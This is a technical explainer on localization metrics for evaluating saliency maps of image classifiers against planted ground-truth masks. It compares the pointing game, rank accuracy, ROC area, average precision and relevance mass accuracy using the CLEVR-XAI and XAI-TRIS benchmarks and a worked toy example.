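# Localization metrics for scoring saliency maps against planted ground-truth masks

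## What is being scored, and against what?

A saliency map ("map" for short) is an array with one number per image pixel, in which a larger number marks a pixel that mattered more to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog", with no explanation. An attribution method is the procedure that computes the map. People use maps to check whether a network has learned the right thing. But different attribution methods often produce different maps for the same image and network, and a map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network.

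One way to check an attribution method is to run it on images where the location of the evidence that decides the label is already known. The benchmark's designer places this evidence at a chosen spot and records which pixels it covers. Those pixels form the planted mask. A localization metric measures how well the method's saliency map agrees with the mask and gives a single number. Several such metrics exist, and which attribution method scores best can depend on the metric used.

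Let the image have N pixels, K of them in the planted mask. The mask fraction is a = K/N, so a 500-pixel mask in a 100 by 100 image has a = 0.05. The map's value at pixel i is s_i. Most metrics need one non-negative number per pixel, but many attribution methods return three signed numbers, one for each colour channel. Pooling is the rule that merges the three into one.

### Seven attribution methods

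Seven methods recur in these benchmarks. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) defines all of them for a network that gives image x the score f_c(x) for class c.

| Method | How a pixel gets its number |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The derivative ∂f_c/∂x_i: how fast the class score changes as the pixel's value changes |
| Integrated Gradients | The gradient averaged along a straight path from a baseline image (often plain black) to the real one, times the pixel's difference from the baseline |
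| SmoothGrad | The mean of the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added |
| VarGrad | The variance of the gradient over such noisy copies, in place of the mean |
| LRP (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation) | A share of the class score, which the method hands back layer by layer, dividing each unit's amount among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, except that the backward pass drops negative values at every ReLU, the common network unit that turns negative inputs into zero |
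| Grad-CAM | A weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps (coarse grids of intermediate values), with average gradients as weights, negatives set to zero and the result enlarged to image size |

### Why photographs will not do

Outlines that people draw around objects in photographs are an unreliable ground truth for saliency maps, because a network that answers "cow" may not have used the cow, or may have used other parts of the image too. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that recognition systems classify cows correctly on alpine pasture and miss or misclassify them on a beach. If the grass contributes to the answer, a map with high values on the grass is right, but a metric that compares the map with the cow's outline will give it a lower score.

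It is hard to say how often this happens. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and found that it identified a water ouzel (a bird that lives by streams) from the surrounding water. When they used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of background, accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points, so no single correction for context would work across classes. They attributed only 9.1 per cent of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to the background. But they got that figure by overlapping attribution maps with object masks, which assumes that the maps are right.

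*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical dataset in which every X-ray showing a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these images will learn to detect the cross, so a correct map will highlight it. A user who expects to see the tumour highlighted will judge the map bad.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to an older, non-neural classifier that recognised horses in photographs. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common on horse pictures than on others. The case became a standard example of a map that was right even though it highlighted something outside the object. The example is less secure than it looks, because Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026)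 found in *Feature salience* that five attribution methods gave high values to a watermark even for neural networks trained on images where the watermark carried no information about the class. A map that highlights a watermark may therefore be picking up a conspicuous shape.

Medical images raise the same difficulty. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two networks to classify tumours in 3,064 brain scans on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. Both networks classified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94 per cent of the time, but the highest value of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour on fewer than 13 per cent of those images. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the networks may have identified the tumour type from the surrounding anatomy, which earlier work on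 the same scans had shown to be possible. The outlines are not enough to tell which happened. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, conclude more generally that annotations record only where a target is, so a localization metric on such data has to use that location as a proxy for what the network used.

### What planting changes

Planting removes much of the doubt, because the designer can ensure that nothing outside the mask predicts the label. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted six kinds of shape (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) onto crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same pool, and used different backgrounds for training and testing. Their networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on the test images, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing, which they could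 only have done by using the shapes.

High accuracy on such images proves that the network uses information from the mask, but not that it uses the whole mask or that the rest of the image has no effect on the output.

The planted evidence must also determine the label, not just correlate with it. In one of their datasets, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues put a watermark on 80 per cent of dog photographs and 20 per cent of cat photographs. A network that used only the watermark would be right 80 per cent of the time, so it could do better by also using the animal. The results are consistent with networks that used both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of cats from dogs, the networks scored 0.92 on images with the same imbalance, 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, and 0.86 when there was no watermark. A mask around the watermark would cover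 only part of what these networks used.

Every localization score rests on the assumption that the model relies on the planted region for its output. If it doesn't, a map that faithfully shows what the model used can score badly, and an unfaithful map can score well.

*XAI-Units* (2025) criticizes synthetic benchmarks because the design of the data fixes what an ideal model would use but does not guarantee that an imperfect trained model uses it too. One answer is to train the model to rely on the planted evidence. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) stamp a small pattern, the trigger, on some training images and change their labels, so that the network learns to base its answer on the trigger. The trigger then serves as the planted evidence. The drawback is that the network being studied has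 an artificial habit. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews other designs, including artificial birds whose class depends on parts such as the beak or wings.

### CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI on CLEVR, an existing test in which a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes. Each shows between 3 and 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, at random places, in 8 colours, 3 shapes, 2 sizes and 2 materials. The questions come in two sets:

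- 39,761 simple questions, each about one property of one object, for instance the material of the only tiny cyan sphere in the scene. The mask is that object's visible pixels.
- 100,000 complex questions, which may involve counting, comparing or spatial relations. The generator stores each question as a short program of between 2 and 24 steps, and the masks come from the sets of objects that these steps return. More than one mask is defensible here, and the choice affects the results.

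Questions have an advantage over plain classification because the same scene gets a different mask when the question changes. A method that highlights every object will therefore not score well.

The model is a Relation Network. A small convolutional network processes the image, and a second network encodes the question. A third part combines pairs of image locations with the question, and the last layers then choose among 28 possible answers. The model answers 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly and 93.3 per cent of the complex ones.

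The images enter the network at 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 pixels. For simple questions, the mask averages 428 pixels, a mask fraction (a) of about 0.026, and ranges from 40 pixels (a = 0.002) to 2,040 (a = 0.125). Grad-CAM has difficulty matching masks this small. The network's layer sizes imply that its last convolutional grid is only 7 by 7, so one cell covers roughly 330 pixels of the image, while the average small object covers 189.

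The central assumption can fail when the network answers incorrectly, so Arras and colleagues score only questions it answered correctly. In one of their examples, the network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball. Several maps highlighted a small brown cylinder, and every method assigned almost no relevance to the ball. The network had apparently used the wrong object, so the maps were correct to exclude the ball.

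Shadows are a weaker point of the benchmark. They fall outside the masks, but a network could use them to work out an object's shape. Yang and colleagues criticize the benchmark for this, and Arras and colleagues concede the point but also ran a relevant check. An object's colour can be found only on the object itself, so if the network relied heavily on shadows for other questions, maps for colour questions should agree with the masks much better. For the three best methods, scores were no more than 0.02 higher on colour questions. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from the attribution maps, whose quality is itself being tested.

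### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, chose much plainer images and took more trouble over the background. Each image is a grey square of 64 by 64 pixels containing one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris, here always a T or an L. The network has to sort the images into two classes. There are four tasks:

- **Linear.** A T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The designers add the shape to the background.
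- **Multiplicative.** The shapes and places are the same, but the shape multiplies the background's values instead of adding to them.
- **Moved and rotated.** A thinner T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees, and the class depends on which of the two it is.
- **XOR.** Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. If both are brighter or both darker, the image belongs to one class; if they differ, to the other. Neither shape alone says anything about the class.

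In the additive tasks, an image is α times the shape plus (1 − α) times the background, so α controls how visible the shape is. A tetromino of four 8 by 8 blocks covers 256 of the 4,096 pixels, a mask fraction of 0.0625, and blurring its edges increases this somewhat. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask includes both possible shape positions, even the empty one, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. But a network could solve the linear task by checking only the top left corner. Clark, Wilming and Haufe accept that a model that uses only part of the mask is equally correct, and they chose their metrics partly for that reason.

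The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a grey ImageNet photograph. Smoothed noise poses a problem in principle because it can make pixels outside the mask useful for classification. A pixel inside the mask has value x₁ = s + n, where s is the signal and n is noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring noise values similar, so a nearby pixel outside the mask may have a value x₂ close to n. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then nearly the pure signal. A good network will therefore subtract x₂, even though x₂ alone has no relation to the class. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

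XAI-TRIS counts a pixel as important only if it has a statistical link to the label, so under its definition a map should not highlight a suppressor. The opposite view is also reasonable, because the network's output does depend on x₂ and a map of that dependence ought to show it. The two views differ on whether a map should describe the data or the network. When backgrounds are smoothed, scoring a map against the planted mask assumes that it should describe the data.

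The benchmark uses logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The designers adjusted α so that a trained model's average test accuracy was at least 80 per cent. The networks are nearly perfect on the XOR task, but all three models stay near 90 per cent on the linear task with white noise, and the objection in *XAI-Units* is stronger there. Like CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark scores only correctly classified images.

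### Three maps on a small image

Real benchmarks are too large to work through by hand, so we use a 10 by 10 pixel image with a planted 2 by 2 mask away from the border. Then N = 100, K = 4 and a = 0.04, which is close to the average for large objects in CLEVR-XAI. We assume the model relies on all four mask pixels and nothing else. Three attribution methods return maps P, Q and R, which are zero wherever the table gives no value.

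| Map | Inside the mask | Outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| P | one pixel at 10 | three pixels at 0.5 |
| Q | all four pixels at 5 | one stray pixel at 6 |
| R | all four pixels at 5 | the twelve pixels around the mask at 4 |

Map P has a strong peak on the evidence but leaves three quarters of it blank. Map Q covers all the evidence, but its highest value is on a pixel unrelated to the answer. Map R also covers all the evidence, but its values stay almost as high just outside its edge, much as they would in a map enlarged from a coarse grid. Ranking the three maps requires first deciding how bad missed evidence is compared with a misplaced peak or spillover.

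## Do the highest-scoring pixels fall inside the mask?

The simplest way to score a map is to sort its pixels by value and check whether the highest-ranked ones lie in the planted mask. This score depends only on the order of the values, so it stays the same if someone squares every value of a non-negative map or divides them all by 1,000. That helps when comparing attribution methods, whose values have different units. A gradient is a rate of change, while an LRP value is a share of the class score, so their sizes can't be compared directly. However, the score ignores how much higher one pixel's value is than another's.

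### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare maps on photographs of crowded scenes. (A journal version followed in 2018.) They name an object category that is present in the photograph, say "dog", compute the map for that category and find its highest pixel. If the pixel lies on any of the annotated dogs, it is a hit; otherwise it is a miss. The accuracy for a category is

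hits / (hits + misses)

and the overall score is the plain mean of the category accuracies. Rare categories therefore weigh as much as common ones. With 90 hits on 100 dog pictures and 5 hits on 10 sheep pictures, the mean over categories is 70 per cent, while pooling all the pictures would give 86. In a planted benchmark with equally many images per class the two figures agree.

The category comes from the annotation rather than the network's prediction, so a map gets a score even when the network misclassifies the picture. Zhang and colleagues chose this because they were testing maps, not classifiers. CLEVR-XAI and XAI-TRIS leave out misclassified pictures.

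They also counted a hit if the highest pixel lay up to 15 pixels outside the object. One of the methods they tested, CAM (a forerunner of Grad-CAM), produces a grid only 7 cells across on its shorter side. They resized the photographs to 224 pixels on that side, so each cell spans 32 pixels, and its centre can be 16 pixels to the left or right of the evidence that activated it. The 15-pixel margin roughly compensates for this offset.

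TorchRay, a code library from Facebook, still uses a default tolerance of 15 pixels for images of any size, although the original reason for it no longer applies. On the 64 by 64 images of XAI-TRIS, 15 pixels is almost a quarter of the width, so an uninformative map can score many hits by chance. The code draws a disc around the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if the disc touches the mask. The disc contains only pixels *closer* than the tolerance, so with a tolerance of 0 it is empty and every map misses every time. The exact rule, which counts a hit only when the highest-scoring pixel is itself inside the mask, needs a tolerance of 1.

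Pointing is trivial when one large object fills the picture, so Zhang and colleagues also reported results on a "difficult" subset. A picture is included for a category if objects of that category cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. TorchRay offers the subset as an option, off by default. Separately, its code skips a category in a PASCAL picture if the annotators flagged every example of it there as difficult. Planted benchmarks can meet both of the subset's conditions by design. Every simple question in CLEVR-XAI would qualify, since the largest mask for these questions covers an eighth of the image and each scene has at least two objects besides the target.

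Each image contributes only a hit or a miss, so the score is noisy on small test sets. With 100 images and a true hit rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A 3-point difference between two methods on such a set is too small to rank them reliably.

### When there is no single highest pixel

The hit rule assumes that the map has one highest pixel, but several pixels can tie. TorchRay leaves users to convert the map to a point themselves. NumPy, the usual Python package for arrays, returns the first maximum in reading order, so it picks the top left corner of a completely blank map. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM returned only zeros for some CLEVR-XAI questions, and they dropped those cases from the analysis. That is defensible, but it favors Grad-CAM, because a user who gets a blank map learns nothing about where the evidence is.

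The problem is more acute in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021). The method gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so ties are normal, and the images contain several targets. White, Ngan and colleagues divided each image into 49 squares, averaged the map within each square, and checked the squares from the highest average down until every target had at least one hit. The score is again hits / (hits + misses). If the first square contains one target, the second contains none and the third contains the remaining target, the map scores 2/3.

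This version requires the map to find everything in the mask, which can be too strict. In their synthetic images, a figure counts as diseased if its large ellipse contains a square and there is also either a triangle or a small ellipse with a thin outline. When the triangle and the thin ellipse are both present, either one is enough. A network could classify such an image from the square and the triangle alone, and a map that correctly left out the thin ellipse would still accumulate misses until the search happened to reach it.

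### Keeping more of the map

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, thought the original game too easy on ImageNet, where pointing at the centre of the photograph did surprisingly well. Working down from the highest value, they keep pixels until these hold p per cent of the map's energy (the sum of all its values). They count a hit only if every kept pixel lies inside the object's bounding box, and they repeat this for a range of p. Accuracy falls as p rises, because a single kept pixel outside the box results in a miss.

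Of the three small maps from the previous section, only map P is a hit at p = 50, because its peak alone holds more than half of the energy. Map Q is a miss at any p because its highest-scoring pixel is the stray one outside the mask. Map R is a miss because its four mask pixels hold less than half of the energy, so some pixels from the ring around them are also kept. The result no longer depends only on the order of the pixels, because their values determine how many are kept.

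Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, took up the extended game and changed two things. They count pixel by pixel, so that each kept pixel inside the box is a hit and each one outside is a miss, and a single stray costs little. They also define energy differently:

E = (number of pixels at or above the threshold) / (number of pixels above zero)

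This is a share of the number of positive pixels, not of their summed values. The peak of map P contains a quarter of the map's positive pixels but most of their sum, so "pointing accuracy at 50 per cent energy" can mean quite different things depending on which share a paper uses.

They report near-zero accuracy at every energy level for a map of random points, which does not fit their own formula. If each point is counted separately, the fraction of random points inside the box should roughly equal the box's share of the image, and ImageNet objects tend to fill much of the image. The all-or-nothing rule of Gu and colleagues would give near-zero accuracy, so the published curves may come from that rule instead. The leading method in those curves changes at E = 67 per cent, so a ranking of methods may hold only at one energy level.

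### The top k pixels

A more common approach is to fix the number of pixels instead of the energy. Let M be the set of mask pixels, T_k the set of the k highest pixels of the map, and |X| the number of pixels in a set X. The top-k intersection is

|T_k ∩ M| / k

that is, the share of the k highest pixels that lie in the mask. Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021), in *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*, used it with k = 1,000, a value they took from earlier work that compared two maps with each other.

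They had a network that estimates where in the world a photograph was taken, and they wanted to know whether it relied on, say, the sky or the vehicles. They assumed the saliency map was correct and used the score to learn about the network, whereas a benchmark uses the same formula to test the map against a mask that is assumed to be correct.

They allowed for widening each region by a few pixels, in case the network used the region's outline. They also divided the score by the region's share of the image (here, the mask fraction a), because a large region collects more of the top pixels simply by being large. A result of 1 or less means the region had little or no influence. They left out regions smaller than 5 per cent of the image, which would exclude the average mask in CLEVR-XAI.

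A fixed k works badly when masks vary in size, because the average score then mostly reflects how big the masks were. With k = 1,000, even a perfect map can score at most 0.43 on CLEVR-XAI's average mask of 428 pixels, and at most 0.04 on its smallest mask of 40 pixels. On the largest mask, which has 2,040 pixels, a map can score 1.00 while ranking more than half of the mask below the background.

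Arras and colleagues avoid this by letting k follow the mask. With K for the mask's own pixel count, relevance rank accuracy is

|T_K ∩ M| / K

*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a comparison of attribution methods for climate models, notes that top-k intersection and rank accuracy are equal when k is the number of pixels in the mask. Both metrics count the selected pixels that fall inside the mask. Top-k intersection divides this count by the number of pixels selected, and rank accuracy divides it by the number of pixels in the mask. In search-engine terms, these ratios are precision and recall, respectively.

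XAI-TRIS (Clark et al.) defines "precision" as the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie in the mask. This is rank accuracy, except that it ranks pixels by absolute value, so a strongly negative pixel sits near the top of the list instead of the bottom. The two metrics are identical for maps without negative values.

In the example K is 4, so rank accuracy looks at the four highest pixels:

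- Map P has one pixel at 10 in the mask, followed by its three faint pixels at 0.5 outside. One of four is right, so the score is 0.25.
- Map Q has its stray pixel at 6, followed by mask pixels at 5. Only three of the four mask pixels fit, so the score is 0.75.
- Map R has its four mask pixels at 5 ahead of the ring at 4. The score is 1.00.

With no tolerance, the pointing game scores P and R as hits and Q as a miss, so P beats Q on this metric despite scoring much lower on rank accuracy. A tolerance of 15 pixels would be meaningless on an image 10 pixels wide, because no two pixels are that far apart.

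Because T_K and M have the same size, every mask pixel missing from the top K is replaced by a pixel outside the mask. The score therefore cannot distinguish missed evidence from false marks. Map P loses three quarters of the score to pixels with a twentieth of its peak value, because no higher-valued pixels were left to fill those places. If those three pixels were zero, the software would fill the places with whichever of the 99 zero pixels it listed first. The formula of Arras and colleagues puts the top pixels in strictly decreasing order, so it does not cover ties.

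Very large masks cause a different problem. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which tests attribution methods on aerial and satellite images, points out that top-k intersection cannot distinguish a meaningful map from an arbitrary one when the reference region covers the whole image, since every pixel is then inside. The range of possible rank accuracy scores shrinks sooner. Once the mask's share of the image, a, exceeds one half, the top K pixels must overlap the mask, and the lowest possible score is 2 − 1/a. With a = 0.8, a map that ranks every outside pixel above every mask pixel still scores 0.75. Planted masks are rarely that large, but the reference regions in aerial images can be.

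### When the model uses only part of the mask

Arras and colleagues object to intersection over union because it favours maps that fill the object's whole surface, while a trained network may rely on parts of it. They argue that their own two metrics assume only that the "major" part of the relevance lies on the object. This is true of relevance mass accuracy but not fully true of rank accuracy, which reaches 1 only if every pixel inside the mask outranks every pixel outside it.

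The linear task of XAI-TRIS shows how much this can lower the score, because the mask includes the L's location even if the network uses only the T's. Ignoring the blurred edges, K = 512. Suppose the network uses only the T's location, and a faithful attribution method returns high values on the 256 pixels there and faint random values everywhere else. The T's pixels take the top 256 ranks. The other 256 ranks go to random pixels from the rest of the image, of which one in fifteen, or about 17, lie in the L. The score is 273/512, or 0.53, even though the map correctly identifies the pixels the network uses. Clark and colleagues moved their precision results to an appendix and based their main analysis on scores that use the whole map.

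The pointing game avoids this fault because it ignores every pixel except the highest-scoring one. It gives map P a full score even though P leaves three quarters of the evidence blank. That is too generous in our example, where we assumed that the model relies on all four pixels. If the model used only the pixel that P marks, the full score would be right and rank accuracy would be unfair to P. Choosing between the two metrics therefore requires knowing how much of the mask the model uses, which can't be determined from the mask itself.

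### Every cut at once

A metric can also use every k from 1 to N, which avoids having to choose one. At each k, we compute the share of mask pixels selected, |T_k ∩ M| / K, and the share of outside pixels selected. Plotting the first against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the score. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen mask pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen outside pixel, with ties counted as half.

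Average precision uses the same sorted list. It takes the precision |T_k ∩ M| / k at the rank k of each mask pixel and averages these values over the K mask pixels. A non-mask pixel near the top of the list lowers the score more than one further down, because it reduces the precision at every mask pixel ranked below it.

Both scores are easy to compute. InterpretDL, an open-source library, flattens the map and the mask into two lists and passes them to standard routines. Quantus, a library of evaluation metrics, includes the ROC area as a ranking metric. Despite its name, InterpretDL's PointGame evaluator does not compute the pointing-game score. According to InterpretDL's *Model Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, it reports precision and recall for the pixels above a threshold, by default a quarter of the map's maximum, together with the ROC area and average precision, which need no threshold.

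For the three maps, the scores based on order come out as follows.

| Map | Pointing game | Rank accuracy | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | hit | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Q | miss | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| R | hit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ROC area for P is the fraction of pairs of one mask pixel and one outside pixel in which the mask pixel scores higher, with ties counting as half. There are 4 × 96 = 384 pairs. The peak scores higher than all 96 outside pixels, which adds 96. Each of the three blank mask pixels scores lower than the three faint pixels and ties with the other 93, which adds 93/2 = 46.5. The total is 96 + 3 × 46.5 = 235.5, so the ROC area is 235.5/384 = 0.61.

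Ties matter more for average precision. The standard routine gives Q 0.80 because it treats the four mask pixels, which share the value 5, as a single block. A program that ranks them one after another behind the stray pixel gets precisions of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 0.68. Published scores for maps with many equal values are hard to compare unless each paper states which convention it uses.

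When the mask is small, the ROC area can be high even for a poor map, so average precision is the safer of the two. For example, in a CLEVR-XAI scene with an average-sized mask of 428 pixels, a map might rank 428 pixels of the *wrong* object first, the right object second and the background last. Rank accuracy is then 0 and average precision is about 0.31. But the ROC area is 0.97, which looks nearly perfect, because each mask pixel still ranks above more than 15,000 background pixels and below only the 428 pixels of the wrong object.

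Maps with negative values cause a further difficulty. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that only the digit could decide the label, and trained 100 networks on them. They computed an LRP map from each network and combined the 100 maps pixel by pixel. Taking the 95th percentile at each pixel gave a ROC area of 0.88; the mean gave 0.50, the same as random maps; and the 5th percentile gave 0.16.

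Bykov and colleagues attribute the low figure to a failure to cover the digit. This cannot fully explain it, because a map that was merely blank over most of the digit would score about 0.5. A score of 0.16 requires digit pixels to rank below the background, so many of them must have had negative values. The mean map probably had digit pixels at both the top and bottom of the ranking, with the background in the middle, so that the two groups cancelled out. More than 90 per cent of the map's positive total lay on the digit, so it was far from random. Ranking by absolute value, as Clark and colleagues do, would move both groups to the top, but Quantus leaves that option off by default.

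### Narrow leads and wide ones

Map R has a perfect score in every column of the table, although a ring of twelve pixels around the mask has values nearly as high as those inside it. The ring doesn't affect these scores because its value, 4, is below the mask's value of 5. The scores would be the same if the ring were at 0.01, where it would be invisible, or at 4.99. Raising it from 4.99 to 5.01 would make no visible difference to the picture, but the pointing game would change from a hit to a miss, average precision would drop to 0.25, and rank accuracy would drop from 1.00 to 0.

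## How much of the map's total lies inside the mask?

The ring in map R, which costs it nothing on the order-based scores, holds more of the map's total than the mask does: its twelve pixels add up to 48 and the mask's four to only 20. Arras and colleagues based their second metric, relevance mass accuracy, on such sums. With M again standing for the set of mask pixels, it is

(sum of s_i over the pixels in M) / (sum of s_i over all N pixels)

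For a map without negative values, the score runs from 0, when the map's total lies entirely outside the mask, to 1, when it lies entirely inside. As with the order-based scores, multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change the score, but squaring the values does.

- Map P has 10 inside the mask and 1.5 outside. The score is 10/11.5 = 0.87.
- Map Q has 20 inside and 6 outside. The score is 20/26 = 0.77.
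- Map R has 20 inside and 48 outside. The score is 20/68 = 0.29.

Rank accuracy put these maps in the opposite order. P comes first here because only mass outside the mask lowers the score, and P has the least of it. P's three blank mask pixels don't lower its score because they add nothing to either sum. Spreading P's 10 units evenly over the four mask pixels would leave its score at 0.87.

Mass accuracy is also the probability that a pixel drawn at random, in proportion to its saliency value, lies inside the mask. This makes it the hit rate of a pointing game that draws its pixel this way, whereas the ordinary pointing game always takes the pixel with the highest value.

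*The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) uses photographs to illustrate the difference from the pointing game. A map for a zebra has 61.6 per cent of its mass on the animal and one for a person has only 14.7 per cent on the person, but both are hits in the pointing game. Maps for a horse and a boat have 64.6 and 52.6 per cent of their mass on the object, but both are misses because the highest pixel falls just outside the outline.

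*G-CAME* (2023) reports both scores for two methods that explain object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object they find. The new method scores 98 per cent on hits and more than 65 per cent on mass, against 86 and 18.4 per cent for the older D-RISE. The G stands for Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting that presumably keeps the map close to the object, so part of the lead on mass may come from the method's design.

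### The same ratio under other names

The ratio was in use before Arras and colleagues named it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, called it the energy-based pointing game. *SS-CAM* (2020) computes it by setting the inside of an object's bounding box to 1 and the outside to 0, multiplying the map by the result, and dividing the sum of what remains by the map's total. Kohlbrenner and colleagues published the ratio in 2020 as attribution localization, along with a version that corrects for the size of the mask. Raatikainen and Rahtu's weighting game first widens the mask by four pixels on every side, in case the network uses the object's edge. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues call the ratio importance mass accuracy.

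Two papers report the share *outside* the mask, so lower is better. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) calls this share the importance mass error, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) calls it the false positive attribution rate.

Calling mass outside the mask a "false positive" assumes that it is a mistake. Geiger and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to three kinds of medical image in which masks mark the disease. With a black baseline image, between 65 and 92 per cent of the mass fell outside the masks. With the best of their own baselines, which were generated healthy versions of the same image, it was still between 60 and 85 per cent. They then set all map values outside the masks to zero, which makes the false-positive rate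 0 by construction, and replaced image pixels in the order of this trimmed map. The classifier's confidence did not fall as fast on any of the three data sets as it should have if the map had found what mattered. The classifier may have used tissue outside the masks, or the altered images may have been too unlike its training images. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

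In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) planted their evidence in a way that removes this doubt. Their networks predict directions, such as where a person is looking, by outputting a vector. A fixed last step keeps the vector's direction and discards its length. In their test images, the left half determines the direction and the right half determines only the length, and separate branches of the network process the two halves. The right half therefore cannot affect the prediction, whatever the network has learned.

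Bin Zaqy and Bent's attribution mass ratio is the mass in the left half divided by the mass in both halves, so an even map scores 0.5. Grad-CAM, applied to the raw vector, scored 0.498 for directions in a plane. For directions in space it scored 0.281, with 72 per cent of the mass on pixels that have no influence. A version that ignores changes in length scored above 0.999 on both. Bin Zaqy and Bent warn against comparing these figures with those from a different measure to which they had given the same name. That measure divides plant photographs by brightness into plant, boundary and background, gives the share of mass in each, and has no ground truth.

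The versions differ mainly in what they do with negative values.

| Name | Source | Values that enter the sums | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass accuracy | Arras and colleagues | Non-negative values, after pooling | 1 |
| Energy-based pointing game | Wang and colleagues | The map as it stands; CAM maps usually have no negative values | 1 |
| Attribution localization | Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Positive values only | 1 |
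| Weighting game | Raatikainen and Rahtu | The map as it stands | 1 |
| Importance mass accuracy | Clark and colleagues | Absolute values, taken before the formula | 1 |
| Importance mass error | Gjølbye and colleagues | Absolute values, written into the formula | 0 |
| False positive attribution rate | Geiger and colleagues | Values capped at the map's 99.9th percentile | 0 |
| Attribution mass ratio | Bin Zaqy and Bent | Absolute values in two regions | 1 |

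Mass accuracy can depend heavily on how negative values are handled. In a two-pixel example from Gjølbye and colleagues, one pixel lies in the mask and the other is a suppressor, which a linear model subtracts from the first, so the weights are +1 and −1. If we treat the weights as the map, mass accuracy is 0.5 with absolute values and 1 with positive values alone. With the raw values it is undefined, because the map's total is zero.

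### When the model uses only part of the evidence

Clark and colleagues added mass accuracy to XAI-TRIS because the metric does not penalize a map for leaving blank the part of the mask that the network does not use. Gjølbye and colleagues likewise want a metric that penalizes false positives and largely ignores false negatives.

In the linear task of XAI-TRIS, a faithful map of a network that checks only the T's location had a rank accuracy of 0.53, because the mask also includes the L's location. If the T's 256 pixels have the value 1 and the other 3,840 pixels have faint random values that average 0.01, the mask contains about 258.6 of the map's total of 294.4, so the mass accuracy is 0.88. Without the faint values, it would be 1.00.

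A map with one positive pixel anywhere in the mask and zeros everywhere else has a mass accuracy of 1, whatever evidence the model used, so Clark and colleagues overstate the metric when they write that a score of 1 signals a perfect explanation. Map P's three blanks, which are errors in our small example, likewise don't lower its score. Mass accuracy measures only mass in the wrong place, so it cannot show whether the model left some of the evidence unused or the attribution method missed it. Clark and colleagues report it alongside the earth mover's distance, which partly accounts for blanks.

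The score responds clearly to misplaced mass. Smoothing the background noise in XAI-TRIS lowered the scores of most methods, and the drop was clearest for mass accuracy on the moved-and-rotated task. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps highlight suppressors, which they count as an error under their definition of importance.

Because mass adds up across regions, the score can also show where the misplaced mass lies. On simple questions in CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients puts an average of 71 per cent of its mass on the target object and 97 per cent on all objects, which leaves 26 per cent on the wrong objects and 3 per cent on the background. The plain gradient puts 49 per cent on the target, 17 per cent on other objects and 34 per cent on the background. Most of the misplaced mass is therefore on other objects for Integrated Gradients but on the background for the plain gradient,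 a difference that matters to anyone trying to fix these methods. Rank accuracy does not allow this subtraction, because enlarging the mask also increases the number of top-ranked pixels counted.

### Extreme pixels and faint noise

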